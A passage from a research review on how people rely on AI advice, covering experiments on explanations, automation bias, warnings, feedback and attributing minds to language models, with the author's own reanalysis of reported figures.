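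Agreement with Theta's wrong answers probably overstates how much people relied on Theta. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. Many participants would therefore have leaned toward the same wrong answers without Theta, and because they didn't give their own answers before seeing Theta's, the experiment couldn't separate these cases from real reliance. This doesn't undermine the comparison between answers with and without explanations, because questions were assigned to the two conditions at random.

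It is less clear why sources helped. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report that people opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time, and suggest that the sources' apparent credibility may have mattered more than their content. But if credibility were the whole explanation, sources should also have made incorrect answers more convincing. The minority who opened the links may have found enough errors to lower average reliance on incorrect answers.

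### Reading the evidence directly

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict of true or false and how certain it was. They could click to open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

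One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, such as two passages that contradicted each other. A third saw only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty.

| | Correct verdicts used | Incorrect verdicts used | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
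| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The small differences between the groups could be due to chance, and d′, again calculated from the percentages, was almost the same in all three. Participants were much better at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones than those in the used-car experiment. Warren and colleagues suggest that being able to read the evidence protected these participants from persuasive explanations. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without the evidence. The claims may also have been easier to judge than car prices. A person who chose to do more research had not necessarily rejected the verdict, since being careful could make sense even when the verdict was probably right.

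People who had a written explanation read less of the evidence. Of these participants, 55–57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. Both groups used the AI's verdicts about equally well, so the explanations may have saved people some reading without making their decisions worse.

People who trusted the AI more were more likely to say they had based their decisions on its explanations (r = .26) and less likely to say they had used the evidence (r = −.29). Trust accounted for about 7–8% of the variation in each. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If distrust leads people to check, those who trust an AI most may be the least likely to discover its errors. But participants rated their trust at the end, so reading the documents could instead have revealed mistakes that made them trust the AI less.

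The correlation of 0.425 in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* comes from the same experiment, which is a chapter of that doctoral thesis. Warren and colleagues report this figure as the correlation between trust and following the AI across all participants. But they also report negative correlations within each of the three groups, from −0.17 to −0.35, even though the groups did not differ measurably in trust. These figures are very unlikely to all be right, and some may have the wrong sign. The correlation of 0.425 is therefore weak evidence about how closely trust and reliance are connected.

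### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles that measured how often people chose the right answer in classification tasks. People given AI advice and explanations were more accurate than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants). Most of that benefit seems to come from the AI's answers, since adding explanations to the AI's advice improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). In the used-car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, an effect of this size would mean about one more right decision per 100 cars.

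The benefit may be even smaller, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects. Haag rated this risk by checking, for example, whether researchers had assigned people to groups properly and whether they had excluded many participants afterwards.

| Risk of bias | Added effect of explanations, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

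When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average effect fell to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15, so the effect in the low-risk studies was not clearly different from zero.

The type of explanation made no measurable difference. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which features mattered, 0.07 for those that showed similar examples, and −0.02 for those that described what would change the AI's answer. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation suits the task, since the same type could make one problem easier and another harder. Most of the variation between studies came from five unusual results, and the average stayed at about 0.10 without them.

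Haag measured overall accuracy but did not separately measure how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice. Even the small average gain could therefore have come from people following a good AI more often, as in the used-car experiment, rather than from people getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Haag's meta-analysis also did not cover links to sources, which led people in Kim and colleagues' experiment to accept more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones.

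## Why do people accept incorrect advice, and what makes them more discerning?

People sometimes accept a machine's incorrect advice even when their own judgement would have been right. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendations over one's own judgement. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, by Pearson, Dror and colleagues, gives the example of fingerprint examiners. A computer searches a database and lists possible matches, with the most likely first. Examiners who rely too heavily on this order declare more false matches near the top of the list and miss more true ones further down.

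People might accept incorrect advice from an AI because they know too little to notice the errors, because they judge advice by features that don't reveal whether it is right, or because they already think well of AI. Evidence supports each explanation, though some of it is weaker than it looks.

### Too little knowledge to notice the error

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how members of the public and doctors use AI advice about skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

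In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They judged each photograph with and without help from an AI that classified 10 of the 12 correctly. One group saw only the AI's label and confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model. The table shows how the advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

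| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They did better overall because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, advice with a written explanation would lower their accuracy by almost 4 points, and the label alone would lower it by 3. The extra harm from written explanations is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 9.3 points.

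*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, quotes the researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the model hurts people more when it is wrong than it helps them when it is right. This can happen even if people don't find wrong advice more convincing. They were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by up to 70 percentage points, while right advice could raise it by only 30. If their unaided accuracy was 70% both on photographs the model got right and on those it got wrong, then right advice with a written explanation corrected about 44% of their wrong answers, while wrong advice turned about 30% of their right answers into wrong ones. They therefore had some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

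GPT-4V wrote an explanation for whatever label the AI had produced, even when the label was wrong. For example, when the AI labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included made-up signs, but often included signs that were unclear or only partly present. Someone without training can see that a mole is lopsided but may not know how lopsided a harmless one can be.

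In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They had to name the disease in each photograph themselves, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without help, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and the AI's advice raised this by 21.5 points. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy changed by about 2 points or less. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors use an explanation to check a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas laypeople use it to form an opinion.

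The small effect of wrong advice on doctors' accuracy is weak evidence that they resisted it, because few of their own diagnoses were correct to begin with. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has accepted incorrect advice, but her accuracy stays the same.

Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called someone "deferential" if that person was right only in cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential people was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (95% interval 0.4 to 13). But this measure also depends on knowledge, because someone who rejects all the AI's mistakes but can't find the right diagnosis still counts as deferential. The AI made about 2.5 mistakes per person, so a doctor who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three-in-four chance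 of counting as deferential.

The same problem affects the finding that deferential members of the public were less accurate before seeing any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest). People who are good at the task are more likely to answer correctly in at least one case where the AI is wrong, which is enough to exclude them from the deferential group.

Confidence is better evidence that expertise helps. Doctors' confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49 when they had written explanations and at 0.08 when they had no AI. Among laypeople, written explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong. Doctors therefore seem to have used the explanations to judge how sure to be, which laypeople could not do.

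### Misleading cues

People who know a subject well can still judge advice by the wrong signs. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team chose two AI teammates from systems that competition entrants had built. On one type of question, the human players agreed on an answer, then saw each AI teammate's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

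The teams used this help well. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers, higher than the 77.6% someone would have scored by always knowing which of the two AIs to believe. When a team was wrong at first and an AI had the right answer, the team failed to correct itself 3.9% of the time. When a team was right at first, the AIs misled it 1.7% of the time.

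These averages hide the situations in which most errors happened. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | At least one AI agreed with the team's first answer | Neither AI agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Team was wrong and missed the right answer | 20 of 31 (64.5%) | 19 of 967 (2.0%) |
| Team was right and switched to a wrong answer | 3 of 604 (0.5%) | 8 of 62 (12.9%) |

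About half of the missed chances came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer. The team was rarely misled, largely because at least one AI usually supported it when it was right. When neither AI did, the team abandoned its right answer about one time in eight.

Teams also missed fewer chances to correct themselves when the two AIs agreed (0.7%) than when they disagreed (6.2%). Gor and colleagues write that teams gave up right answers more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong one, but their table shows no such errors in 421 cases of agreement. They may mean the 12.9% rate for cases in which neither AI supported the team. The table's totals add up to 1,664, but the tournaments produced only 1,440 answers of this type, so all these rates are approximate.

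Agreement was a useful cue in the quiz because the AIs were often right when they agreed. In the used-car experiment, people followed the advice more when the verdicts agreed, even though agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Gor and colleagues also tested how well each of 57 features of the AIs' explanations, on its own, predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations a team chose. The best predictors of whether the AI was right included how well it had understood the question (76% of predictions correct) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). More superficial features predicted the teams' choices, such as whether an explanation contained quotation marks (70%), how similar in meaning it was to the question (66%) and how many words the two shared (63%). Citing specific clues from the question was among the best predictors of both the AI's correctness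 and the teams' choices.

Players may have been less superficial than this suggests. A quotation from the question can show which clue an answer rests on, so it is sensible to look for one. In one round, one AI agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's citation of the question, switched to its answer and were right. GPT-4o, which rated how well each AI had understood the question, may have recognised some right answers and rated their explanations more highly for that reason.

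Explanations also accounted for few of the players' revised answers. Gor and colleagues reviewed 682 of these and attributed about 4% to an explanation, 34% to the players' own knowledge and 55% to agreement between the AIs. Players who relied on their own knowledge were right about 90% of the time, so knowing the subject was still the best guide when the AIs disagreed.

An AI's tone is a cue that may be unrelated to its accuracy. For an experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions with four possible answers each. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six were correct. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten to begin with "Amazing question!" and include emojis and a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

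The friendly tone roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to 67%. If tone had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the friendly tone increased agreement with right answers by almost as much, and that difference would arise about 6% of the time if tone had no effect. The tone therefore probably made people more willing to accept advice in general, without affecting their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

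The friendly tone had no clear effect on people's accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. With four possible answers, people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily choose another wrong one.

### Favourable attitudes to AI

Pearson and colleagues tested whether people follow advice more readily because it comes from an AI. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half AI-generated, and asked which were real. Each face came with a prediction. Some participants read that the predictions came from an AI and others that they came from humans, but the researchers had made up all the predictions, and exactly half were correct. Pearson and colleagues compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people judged such faces without guidance and were right 67% of the time.

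| | Agreed with correct guidance | Agreed with incorrect guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance said to come from an AI | 76.3% | 44.8% |
| Guidance said to come from humans | 75.5% | 41.8% |
| Expected if people ignored the guidance | 67% | 33% |

The small difference between AI and human guidance could easily be due to chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that people favour advice because it comes from a machine. It also doesn't show whether people favour a machine's judgement over their own.

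The last row of the table suggests that the guidance pulled people towards its answer about equally whether it was right or wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they followed it more often when it was correct. But someone who ignored it and judged 67% of the faces correctly would still agree with 67% of the correct guidance and 33% of the incorrect guidance. The guidance raised both figures by roughly ten points.

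Signal detection analysis gives the same result. The guidance made people more willing to accept it but did not change how well they distinguished correct guidance from incorrect. Average d′, which measures this ability, was 0.90, and a person who ignored the guidance would have scored about 0.88. Pearson and colleagues describe d′ as the ability to tell real faces from generated ones, but they calculated it from how often people agreed with correct and incorrect guidance.

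After the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Those who agreed less with negative statements, such as finding AI sinister, had a lower d′. Among people with AI guidance, d′ fell by 0.19 for each point less they agreed on the five-point scale, or roughly three fewer right answers in 100. Agreement with positive statements about AI was not clearly related to d′.

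The link between attitudes and d′ was not clear among people with human guidance, and Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people. But the paper reports no direct test of whether the groups differ, and a clear link in only one group does not show that they do. The guidance was also right no more often than chance, so following it more could only do harm, whereas the same attitude might help someone whose AI is usually right.

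The chatbot experiment supports that interpretation. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Across all six questions, the two effects cancelled out. People who felt familiar with a question's topic showed the same pattern.

People who rated themselves as more familiar with AI and chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and showed no clear loss of accuracy when it was right. The gain across all six questions was too small to rule out chance. But familiarity was the only personal characteristic in the study that seemed to reduce one kind of error without clearly increasing the other.

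### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people accept wrong advice because it shapes their opinion from the start, asking them to decide first might help. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a way of designing systems so that people have to think before they can accept advice. Gor and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) as evidence that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance. But in the experiment on student dropouts, people who had to answer first accepted more incorrect advice.

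Xu and colleagues varied when the public and the doctors saw the AI's advice. Half of the participants made a diagnosis and then saw the advice. The other half saw the advice first, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. Among the public, the share of deferential people was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but this difference could be due to chance. Among doctors given written explanations, the share was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first.

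Columbia DBMI presents the result for doctors as a weak point in their resistance to AI errors, but the groups were tiny. With 153 doctors spread over eight conditions, each group had about 19 people, so a difference of 19 percentage points is about four doctors. The measure also has the same problem as before, since it classes people who can't find the right diagnosis as deferential.

Whether people decided before seeing the AI's advice made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Among the public, the two orders differed by half a point, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to 2.6. Among doctors, they differed by 2 points, with an interval from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. If deciding first protected people from some of the AI's mistakes, the benefit was either small or offset by correct advice they rejected.

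The quiz shows how such an offset could arise. When teams' first answers were wrong, they missed 16.9% of their chances to correct themselves if they were confident, compared with 1.1% if they were unsure. When their first answers were right, confident teams were misled less often (1.3%, compared with 8.8% for unsure teams, though the 8.8% is only about three cases). A design that makes people more committed to their first answers could therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

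Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This could be worthwhile where accepting a wrong diagnosis from the AI is worse than rejecting a correct one, but their results don't show that it makes people more accurate overall.

### Warnings and checking

A general warning that an AI makes mistakes may lower people's trust in all its answers, right and wrong. In the chatbot experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, which made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and less accurate when it was right.

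A warning about a particular answer could help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice if the AI's uncertainty predicted its mistakes. In the Columbia article, lead researcher Orson Xu says that a good health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. In the quiz, however, the AIs' stated confidence was little better than chance at identifying the right answer when the players and the AIs disagreed. Different developers had built the systems, so 90% confidence from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another.

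Participants in the chatbot experiment could also use any website to check the answers, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no measurable difference to whether they checked it. Those who trusted chatbots less checked more, so checking reflected their general attitude to chatbots more than doubt about a particular answer.

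Visiting ordinary websites did not make people measurably more accurate. This is probably weak evidence about checking in general, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately wrote questions on which search results conflict or mislead. People who consulted another AI tool or an AI-generated search summary were somewhat more accurate overall, but they chose to do so and may have differed from the others in other ways.

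### Learning from results

Participants in the face experiment judged all 80 faces without learning whether the guidance was right, so they had little chance to discover that it was useless. Quiz players got feedback throughout the tournament and could act on it.

In another part of the quiz, an AI could answer as soon as it was confident, without the players' approval. A wrong answer could cost the team points and its chance to answer. Players could prevent this by muting an AI for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. The team immediately muted the AI.

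Gor and colleagues estimated how many points each team would have scored without muting. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they muted an AI at the best moment only 9% of the time and too late 73% of the time, when it may already have lost them points. The ninth team, whose players were strong, muted too readily and lost some of the AIs' right answers.

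In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people who saw a statistical model's errors abandoned it even though it was better than they were. The quiz players, by contrast, were often better than the AIs at knowing when to answer. When players answered first, 20% of their answers were wrong, compared with 29% for the AIs. They also muted AIs up to 30% more often on topics where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning, and let them answer on literature and military history. Feedback seems to have taught players something about where the AIs failed, as well as how often.

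Teams also became better at picking the right answer when the two AIs disagreed. Their success rate in these cases rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament, and the improvement was clearest on the hardest questions. Greater willingness to accept advice alone would not explain this improvement, because the players had to choose between conflicting answers.

Practice may not explain all of this improvement. Each round had its own theme, and the tournaments ended with knockout rounds, which eliminated weaker teams. The players were also enthusiasts who could discuss each answer with their teammates and soon found out whether it was right. A person using a chatbot alone for medical advice has none of these advantages.

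## Do people trust an AI more when they attribute a mind to it?

Trust depends on what kind of mind people attribute to the AI. People who think a language model can reason and remember tend to take more of its advice. People who think it may be conscious say they trust it more in general, but they don't take more of its advice. Those who attribute emotions to it seem to take slightly less. Most of this evidence is correlational, and little of it separates correct advice from incorrect advice.

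### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Psychologists often use a 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman to describe how people judge each other's trustworthiness. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues quote its definitions in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much someone seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is the perception that someone sticks to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable.

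A patient can judge a surgeon's ability from the results of past operations alone, but to judge the surgeon's benevolence or integrity she needs theory of mind, the capacity to attribute goals and beliefs to others. The surgeon may recommend an operation because it would help her or because it pays well, and the recommendation would sound the same in both cases. Similarly, a surgeon who admits to a past mistake may be honest on principle or may know that the records would reveal it.

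Lee and See adapted the three qualities to machines and called them performance, purpose and process. Process is whether the machine's algorithms suit the situation, which a person can assess without attributing a motive to anything. Purpose is closer to benevolence, because it is the perception that the machine is well disposed towards its user. People can also consider the motives of the machine's makers, as the Vienna residents did when they trusted a carbon-footprint tool because they believed researchers had built it.

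*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that distinguishes performance trust from moral trust, which depends on whether a system seems ethical and sincere. The importance of moral trust varies with the system. In a preprint comparing 20 AI systems, perceived performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, while perceived morality was stronger for autonomous killer drones. Everett and colleagues expect sincerity to matter more for chatbots than it did for earlier algorithms, because chatbots have a reputation for "lying" when they produce false statements.

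### The objection that nobody can trust an AI

Some philosophers deny that people can trust an AI at all. Everett and colleagues quote one critic who calls the idea "conceptual nonsense" and another who writes that "people trust people, not technology". These philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. On this view, to trust someone is to expect them to act out of good will or because they recognise a commitment. An AI has no good will and can't recognise a commitment, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but can't trust it.

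The critics also worry that if a company presents its AI as a trustworthy agent, people may hold the system, rather than its developers, responsible for harm.

Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat an AI as something they can trust even if the philosophers are right about what trust is. In another preprint, participants thought "I trust the AI" sounded natural, whereas the same statement about the moon or the number five did not. This is some evidence that people put AI in a different category from other objects. But the moon and the number five don't do anything for people, and people also talk about trusting a rope, which is useful but has no mind. The contrast might therefore reflect the AI's usefulness more than any mind people see in it.

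The two sides partly mean different things by "trust". If trust is only a willingness to depend on an AI's output, it doesn't require the AI to have good will. A doctor can trust an X-ray program in this sense because it is usually right, and the objection gives her no reason to stop. The objection applies more to people who trust a chatbot because it seems to care about them. If the chatbot has no good will, their trust rests on a false belief, even if its answers are accurate.

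### How people infer trustworthiness from cues

People can't directly observe whether an AI deserves their trust, so they have to infer it from cues. Schlicker and colleagues describe this process in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which borrows from research on how people judge personality. For example, people may infer that someone is extraverted because they are talkative and wear colourful clothes. Cues to an AI's trustworthiness include its past outputs, its stated accuracy, the look of its interface and what colleagues say about it.

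In this model, an AI's actual trustworthiness depends partly on who is using it. Suppose two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want an AI that recognises at least 90% of melanomas. An AI that recognises 95% of melanomas on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets that standard for the first person but not for the second.

For a person's estimate to be accurate, four things have to go right:

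1. The cue has to be relevant, meaning that it is connected with whether the system deserves trust. For the doctor with the X-ray program, its accuracy on similar patients is relevant, while the fame of the company that made it is much less so.
2. The cue has to be available. The quality of the images used to train the program would be informative, but the company may not disclose it.
3. The doctor has to detect the cue. The program's test results may be behind a link that she doesn't notice, or she may be too rushed to look for them.
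4. She has to use the cue properly, which means interpreting it correctly and giving it the right weight. Laypeople often give a few experiences of their own more weight than the results of large-scale testing. People also tend to count a system's errors more heavily when they come early.

Schlicker and colleagues give human-likeness as an example of a cue that may be irrelevant. People often trust human-like machines more, even though a designer can give a name and a friendly voice to a program that performs badly. A doctor who trusted a program more because it seemed human would have detected the cue easily but given it too much weight.

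Many cues come from other people's assessments. The doctor can see from a certification label that an inspector approved the program, which saves her from testing it herself. But the inspector may have used different standards, such as average accuracy when she cares most about accuracy for children. She could then wrongly conclude from the label that the program is trustworthy for her purposes.

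The model is theoretical, and Schlicker and colleagues did not test it with an experiment of their own. It shows where a judgement can fail, but not how much weight people give to the impression that an AI has a mind, or whether that impression leads them to better or worse decisions.

### Attributed intelligence and attributed emotion

Earlier experiments found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice. These features could have made the car seem cleverer, more capable of feeling, or both, so the experiments couldn't show which impression mattered. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) measured these two impressions separately. In this preregistered study, 410 American adults answered questions about ChatGPT's mind and did a task with its advice, in random order.

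Participants first rated whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, from 1 (clearly not) to 100 (clearly). The average rating was about 22, and 43% of participants chose 1. They then used a similar scale to rate how capable ChatGPT is of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

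Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers (62.7%). It contradicted the first answer in 39% of cases, and participants switched in 58% of those.

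Colombatto and colleagues planned to recruit 200 people, but the evidence for a link between attributed consciousness and switching was inconclusive at that point, so they kept recruiting up to a preregistered limit. In the final sample, the correlation was slightly negative (r = −0.10).

They assessed this result with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were roughly 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings and switching were unrelated than if they were positively correlated. When the alternative was a correlation in either direction, the factor was only about 2, which is inconclusive. The study is therefore good evidence that people who see ChatGPT as conscious are not more inclined to take its advice, but it doesn't settle whether they are less inclined.

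The results for the other mental states were clearer. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched to its answers more often, and people who attributed more experience to it switched less often. The data made the odds that intelligence helps predict switching 635 times as high, and the odds that experience does 108 times as high. A conventional test gave weaker support for the link with experience (p = 0.042).

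The links are modest at most, even where the evidence for them is strong. Among people who attributed little experience to ChatGPT, those who rated its intelligence 25 points higher switched about 8 percentage points more often. This is small relative to the variation in people's switching rates, which had a standard deviation of around 37 points. Colombatto and colleagues describe the negative link with experience as weak.

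These opposing links may explain why rating ChatGPT as more conscious had no positive link with switching. People who gave it higher consciousness ratings also tended to attribute more experience to it and, to a lesser extent, more intelligence, so the two links could have roughly cancelled out. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take memory and knowledge as signs that a system is accurate, but that an emotional system might seem volatile or biased.

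The researchers did not manipulate what participants believed about ChatGPT's mind, so the study can't show that these beliefs changed their decisions. Intelligence ratings were similar whether participants did the task first (60) or gave their ratings first (58), so the advice in the experiment probably did not affect those ratings much. But people's earlier experiences with AI could have influenced both their ratings and their decisions. People who often used social AI, such as the companion app Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. People who often used digital assistants such as Siri took more of its advice.

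The study also doesn't report separately how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice, but its totals allow an estimate. The table assumes that people changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them.

| Per 1,000 questions | Contradictory advice was right | Contradictory advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 192 | 194 |
| Person switched | 114 | 111 |
| Share accepted | about 60% | about 57% |

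When participants disagreed with the advice, they could barely tell whether it was right. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, which was not measurably better than that of their first answers. If people who saw ChatGPT as intelligent were no better at judging the advice than other participants, they would have accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, in about equal measure.

This advice didn't come from ChatGPT, so ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence could hardly have helped anyone judge the advice. It was more accurate for some participants than for others, but these differences were unrelated to how intelligent they thought ChatGPT was. The real ChatGPT would probably have answered more of the questions correctly, and people who considered it intelligent might then have benefited from following its advice more often. In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model's terms, apparent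 intelligence may be a relevant cue to a capable system's accuracy, but the experiment made it irrelevant.

### Presenting a language model as a companion

Researchers can test whether attributing a mind to an AI causes people to rely on it by changing what people believe about its mind. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. Three groups of participants each watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth group watched no video.

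The videos drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to explain a complex system. The machine video explained how a model produces text, and the tool video explained what models are good for. The companion video described models as potential social partners with intentions. People also explain one another's behaviour through intentions when they apply theory of mind.

In the first experiment, 470 people rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher average ratings than the other groups for cognitive capacities such as remembering (5.0 compared with 4.5) and for emotional capacities (2.2 compared with 1.6). Seeing more of a mind in the models did not lead them to report more trust in the models' outputs. Their average trust rating was 4.31, compared with 4.77 among people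 who had watched the tool video, and the other two groups fell in between.

The second experiment, with 604 people, tested reliance. Participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with advice from Theta, the fictional language model that Kim and colleagues had used. Theta was right half the time. Half of its explanations contradicted themselves, and these contradictions were equally common for right and wrong answers.

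| Video | Agreement with Theta's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but the differences in agreement could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also found that people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, whichever video they had seen. Attributing emotional capacities had no clear link with agreement. The cognitive result matches Colombatto and colleagues' finding for intelligence, but the emotional result does not match their negative finding for experience.

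The correlation for cognitive capacities is also small enough to explain why the companion video had no visible effect on reliance. Each additional point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. If attributing these capacities caused the extra agreement, the half-point rise in the first experiment would increase agreement from 75% to only about 76.5%. With about 150 people per group, the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably, so it rules out a large effect of the companion video on reliance but not a small one.

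An AI's performance may also change people's beliefs about its mind. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta's flawed answers rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.4, compared with 5.8 for those who had not. The tool group showed a similar drop, but there was no clear drop across all the groups combined. Someone who has seen a chatbot contradict itself may both think it less intelligent and stop following its advice. Belief in its intelligence would then correlate with following its advice, even if the belief had no effect on the decision.

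The machine video did reduce reliance on self-contradictory answers. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of these answers, compared with an average of 62% across all groups, but they were as willing as others to accept consistent answers. Thinking of the model as a mechanism may have made them more alert to its flaws.

In this experiment, watching for contradictions couldn't help people choose the right answer, because contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones. Participants were correct about 45% of the time in both cases. The machine video might help more when contradictions are a sign of error, as in Kim and colleagues' original experiment, where they occurred only in explanations of wrong answers.

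As in that experiment, agreement probably overstates reliance, because participants saw Theta's answers before giving their own. They agreed with 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Warmth, competence and empathy

A chatbot's behaviour can also influence how human it seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) changed this behaviour by giving written instructions to Gemini 2.0, a Google language model. The 115 participants, mostly young adults, each had 18 exchanges with the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. They rated it on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

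The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for about half of the participants, and its cognitive and affective empathy for the others. Cognitive empathy, which overlaps with theory of mind, means working out what another person is thinking or feeling, and affective empathy means sharing those feelings. A chatbot can express either kind without having any feelings. Each trait had a minimal, medium and maximal level, and the table shows how average ratings changed from the lowest level to the highest.

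| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear change |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, although it did not make the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without increasing trust. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so a chatbot that is already fairly competent or friendly may gain little from becoming more so.

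Competence may explain the effect of cognitive empathy on trust. Instructing the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of its competence by 0.80 points, but their ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. Participants may have noticed more helpful answers rather than a better understanding of their state of mind.

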